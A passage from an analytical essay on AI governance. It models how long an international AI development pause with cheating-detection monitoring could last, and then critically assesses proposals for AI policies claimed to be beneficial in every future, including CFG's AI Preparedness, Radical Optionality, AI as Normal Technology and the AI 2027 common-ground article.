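| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The required monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
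|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, close to the end of a 36-month pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Countries take two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |
| Both countries also commit to equal safety research, which inspectors verify | 25.5 |

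In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. For an agreement to last that long in Gan's model, it would need much better terms than those in the basic example. One option is to limit the growth of computing power as well, because that growth makes a secret project faster. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The conclusion that monitoring must become more intensive as computing power grows is more reliable than any of the dates.

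The risk of catastrophe also affects how long an agreement can hold. The basic example assumes a 40% risk if both countries race and 10% if both pause. Gan also tries the risks from the simulations, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. With those risks, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart therefore becomes believable only after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

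With a full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain less by avoiding a race and so will pay less for monitoring. The agreement can then hold for only about three days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. A supporter of a pause who accepts a low p(doom) for the sake of argument may therefore also have to accept that governments would be less willing to pay for the inspections a pause needs.

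## Policies said to be good in every AI future

Some writers think governments can put off the choice between speed and delay. They argue that whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous, governments will need experts who understand it, early warning of accidents and better defences against cyberattacks. If policies that meet these needs help in every plausible future, people can support them without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is.

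Four questions help test a claim that a policy is good in every AI future. Is the policy specific enough to fail? Has anyone compared it with other uses of the same money and attention? Did its supporters look for futures in which it does harm? If people with opposing views support it, do they have independent reasons?

### Twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommends 20 policies in CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026). It chose them to perform well in five different futures:

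- **Plateau:** progress slows, and capable models spread widely.
- **Big AI:** progress continues, and a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete, and safety suffers.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own research and improves very quickly.

CFG began with more than 40 candidate policies. Seven staff members separately scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how well it would work in each scenario, noting any in which it could backfire, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept the 20 that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to policies that had many votes and that evaluators felt confident about. It planned to flag a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators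 saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

One of the 20 policies is to invest in industries that AI companies will need, such as robotics, advanced manufacturing and product testing. Europe and foreign AI companies would then depend on each other.

| Scenario | CFG's assessment of the policy |
|---|---|
| Big AI | Most valuable, because Europe avoids becoming a mere customer of the dominant companies |
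| Arms Race | Important, because it gives Europe leverage |
| Plateau | Useful, because Europe gains more from putting AI to work |
| Diplomacy | Strengthens Europe's negotiating position |
| Takeoff | Less relevant, because rapid automation may bypass traditional industry |

The exercise makes planners consider what the policy would do in a Takeoff, where it looks weak. But the assessments describe benefits without weighing them against costs, so "good in every future" here means that the policy brings some benefit in every future. Europe would pay for the factories and testing centres in every scenario, and in a Takeoff the policy could easily lose money.

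A method like this can filter out policies that suit only one forecast. It can't show how large the benefits are or how likely each future is, and CFG acknowledges that the method relies on expert judgement instead of quantitative modelling. The evaluators all work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so they may share its blind spots.

The filter can also discard valuable policies. Suppose one policy gains 1 point in each of the five scenarios, while another gains 50 points in the Takeoff scenario and none in the other four. A test of broad usefulness favours the first, although the second is worth ten times as much on average if the scenarios are equally likely. CFG warns that its list may omit important policies that suit only one scenario.

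CFG also says that the policies depend on one another and that adopting only some could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities, but the evaluators scored each policy separately. If each of the 20 policies had an independent 90% chance of adoption, Europe would have only about a 12% chance of adopting them all, and CFG rates the political prospects of three of them as low. Europe will therefore probably adopt only part of the package, and CFG didn't test how well part of it would work.

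### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of *transformative AI*, with effects at least as great as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
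2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building the capacity to do this takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

The first of these assumptions is about the probability that transformative AI arrives soon, though none of them includes a probability of catastrophe. Winter and Bullock accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress stalls.

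Under these proposals, companies would report safety test results and security measures to the government, publish information that is less sensitive, and undergo audits. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test AI models, help companies guard their secrets, and hire many more experts.

Winter and Bullock say governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting money, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

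That depends on the size of the effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working.

| Increase in the chance of a good transition, if the measure works | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.5 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $50 billion |
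| 20 percentage points | $1 trillion |

The measure loses money in the first row and returns a thousand times its cost only in the last. A larger stake would make the first row worthwhile too, but the argument would then share a weakness with Pascal's wager. If the measure also had a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be zero however large the stake. Winter and Bullock recognise this danger and apply their argument only to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Governments therefore have to establish that first, on grounds other than the 5% argument.

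### Is the burden on companies negligible?

Winter and Bullock say their policies would reduce risk with hardly any effect on innovation. Their best evidence is about reporting. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. None objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. California and New York now require companies to publish safety plans much like those they were already writing voluntarily.

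More ambitious measures have greater downsides. Winter and Bullock say that audits are slightly more burdensome than reporting, that having to publish trade secrets harms companies, and that whistleblower laws can lead to frivolous lawsuits.

They also want agencies, not legislators, to define which AI models the rules cover, because fixed definitions become outdated as technology changes. A California bill in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. But Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the threshold to reassure start-ups, and a definition that an agency can change offers less reassurance. Support from the largest companies is weak evidence of how start-ups would fare because, as Sarma and colleagues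 point out, badly designed rules can favour established companies that can afford to comply.

The more modest measures probably impose a small burden, so they do not dominate, but their break-even probability is low. For example, reporting might lower the value of a future where nobody needs the reports by 0.01 points on the 100-point scale, and add 1 point where governments do need them. It would then be worthwhile if the chance of needing them were above about 1%. Anyone who accepts the first and third assumptions would probably put the chance higher than that.

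Winter and Bullock tell people who want strict rules to support these policies anyway, while campaigning for more. But their own account of American lawmaking suggests this is risky, because a weak federal law could replace stricter state laws and stay in force for years. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, that regulations are hard to change once adopted, and that Congress usually overrides state laws in the same bill that creates federal rules.

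### Could governments misuse the new capacity?

Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. But people might want the government to have those powers in a real emergency.

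The government already had these powers, so the dispute is weak evidence about what it would do with more experts and better information. But it does cast doubt on one of the protections Winter and Bullock propose, having the White House supervise agencies, because that would help little if the White House itself wanted to misuse them.

Policies that build regulatory capacity also face the objection that regulators with more capacity will regulate when they don't need to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that strong regulation becomes necessary, and that new capacity raises the chance of handling that case well from 30% to 60%. Handling it well gains 50 points, while unnecessary heavy regulation loses 20. The capacity is then worth having unless it raises the chance of heavy regulation in the other 80% of cases by more than about 19 percentage points. Winter and Bullock expect a well-informed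 government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. If so, the capacity would have a second benefit instead of a drawback, but they offer little direct evidence of how large either effect would be.

### Policies that help under one view and harm under another

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They recommend *resilience*, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and they sort resilience policies into four groups:

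1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building knowledge and institutions, for example through research on risks and more technical expertise in government.
3. Preparing practical defences, such as early warning systems and incident reporting.
4. Spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

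Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these policies to help whatever happens with AI. They say the fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They say *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, they say nonproliferation would concentrate the market and leave everyone relying on a few models with the same weaknesses.

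Narayanan and Kapoor define a robust policy as one that stays helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions are wrong. By that definition, neither the fourth group nor nonproliferation is robust. Yet they reject nonproliferation, while advising governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course. They defend this difference by arguing that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce, and that a government needs a better justification for restricting people's freedom than for funding defences.

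Being ready to change course helps little once a company has released a model openly, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a release gains 4 points if AI stays normal and loses 36 if the release helps produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. Releasing the model is then worthwhile only if the probability of the second outcome is below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because they think such probabilities have no sound basis. But a government that allows the release is still acting as if the danger were small enough to accept.

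In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They count a measure as more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think restricting the leading models would keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation for only a few months, because open models are close behind. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security weaknesses, and improve how orders for synthetic biological material are screened.

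Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience puts no costs on AI companies. This is true of better security in hospitals, but not of the transparency and audit requirements they also support. Government would have to do most of the work, including passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. When they wrote, even measures that both sides of the AI debate supported had produced no concrete federal action.

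Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why nobody may build resilience even if everyone wants it. The benefits are spread across society, while the burden falls on the few who have to slow down, limit their products or maintain emergency capacity. A policy could therefore be good in every future and still not be adopted.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a military version in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than concentrate on winning the race to AGI or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and hope to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

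### Would anyone notice if the policy failed?

A vague policy can seem good in every future because nothing would count as failure. CFG recommends reducing Europe's dependence on others for energy, materials and security, and a government could claim success after almost any reduction. Its proposal for special zones where companies can build data centres quickly is easier to check. Permits can now take more than four years, and the European Commission wants to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If permits in the zones took just as long and companies built little extra capacity, the policy would have failed.

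Winter and Bullock also propose measures that people could check, such as reporting rules and more money for the US government's AI testing centre. Their overall strategy is harder to test, because they say that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't say what evidence would show that this point had come. A government could therefore go on preparing for too long and still believe it was following the strategy.

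Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for particular crises with a public registry. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the steps the organisation would take and the resources it would commit. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if one of its triggers occurred and it did nothing.

### Better than what?

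"No regret" is stricter in decision theory than in ordinary policy writing, because regret there is the shortfall from the best available alternative. Suppose an early warning system for AI gains 2 points in every future, while spending the same money on preventing pandemics gains 3. The warning system helps in every future, but it is not a no-regret policy in the stricter sense, because pandemic prevention always gains more.

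CFG gave each evaluator only ten votes, so they had to choose between policies. This does compare policies, but only those on CFG's own list, and without estimates of what each would cost. Winter and Bullock's 5% argument is less help in choosing, because it would justify nearly every plausible measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that a similar argument, based on the high cost of being unprepared, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

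The main constraints may be expert staff and legislative time rather than money. Private companies can pay AI experts many times what governments do, and Congress passes few laws and has little time for each. A government that accepted the 5% argument would still have to decide which experts to hire first and which bill to pass this year.

Policies that also solve present problems do better in this comparison. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would help with attacks that already happen, and screening orders for dangerous biological material would help against attackers who never used AI. Such policies may still not be the best use of the money, but their value depends much less on any forecast about AI.

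### Did anyone look for futures in which the policy does harm?

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making look for the conditions in which a strategy fails. CFG asked its evaluators a similar question, but its 100 published assessments (20 policies in five scenarios) include no prediction that a policy would do harm. The least favourable contain phrases such as "less urgent". Filtering out harmful policies should produce a list like this, and none of the 20 has a controversy flag.

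However, CFG's scenario assessments leave out some possible harms that are easy to think of. More computing capacity could make a Takeoff faster or harder to stop, yet CFG's assessment of that scenario mentions only Europe's need for the capacity. CFG also wants Europe to be able to restrict access to its chipmaking technology if another country threatens Europe's interests. It discusses the danger of retaliation when it describes the policy, but not when it assesses the scenarios. None of CFG's summaries of the five scenarios ends with humanity permanently losing control of AI.

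Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption implies a future in which their strategy does badly. If building capacity takes five years and dangerous AI arrives in two, the government will have neither strict rules nor the ability to write good ones. Sarma and colleagues admit a similar problem with their own recommendations. They think many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and advise starting immediately with whatever governments can do quickly. Winter and Bullock could reply that strict rules written in ignorance might fail too. That is plausible, but both strategies would then do badly in that future, and someone would have to compare them.

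The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could fail if a rival mistook defence for preparation to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. Countermeasures against a rival's AI weapons could cause the same fear, especially if the rival couldn't tell how well the countermeasures worked.

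Narayanan and Kapoor pass this test most clearly, because they name a future in which some of their own recommendations would do harm.

### When opponents agree

In July 2025, some of the people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and some who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans, met at a workshop. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two groups then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together.

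Both groups want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to have more technical expertise and to watch for a company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems and that its spread through the economy is generally good.

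Agreement between two groups on a policy is better evidence for it if their reasons are independent. Suppose one group's reason has a 70% chance of being right and the other's has a 60% chance. If the reasons are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is right. If both depend on the same premise, the second reason adds much less.

Transparency is a strong candidate for a policy that is good in every AI future. *AI 2027* warns especially about rapid self-improvement that the public doesn't know about, while Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence about how people use and misuse ordinary AI. They agree less about alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor find it helpful but expect to rely heavily on other safeguards. *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential. The two sides would probably disagree about how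 much to spend on alignment research. Asterisk's article also doesn't settle what a government should do if it discovers a secret project.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, Jackson (2026) gives another independent reason for resilience, arguing that a country which handles AI accidents well will keep more of AI's benefits and could overtake one that adopted AI first. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from advanced AI, but the first loses 4 units a year to accidents and misuse and the second loses only 1. If the second starts two years later, its total net gains catch up six years after the first one started. A government that cared only about economic competition would therefore have a reason to invest in resilience. However, Jackson's four scenarios all assume large benefits from AI, so they don't test whether the investment would be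 worthwhile if the benefits were small.

Several of these groups also influence one another, so their opinions are not wholly independent when they all recommend more expertise in government. CFG took many of its candidate policies from a study that its researchers wrote with colleagues from RAND Europe and several universities. Sarma and colleagues thank both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for comments on their report. The joint article had no authors who oppose all new AI rules or who want to ban advanced AI, so it can't show that those people would agree.

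Opposing groups can also make the same mistake. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If AI can do this sooner, the shared policies could still be right, because both groups recommended them for any possible future, but governments would have less time than either group expected to train auditors and hire experts.
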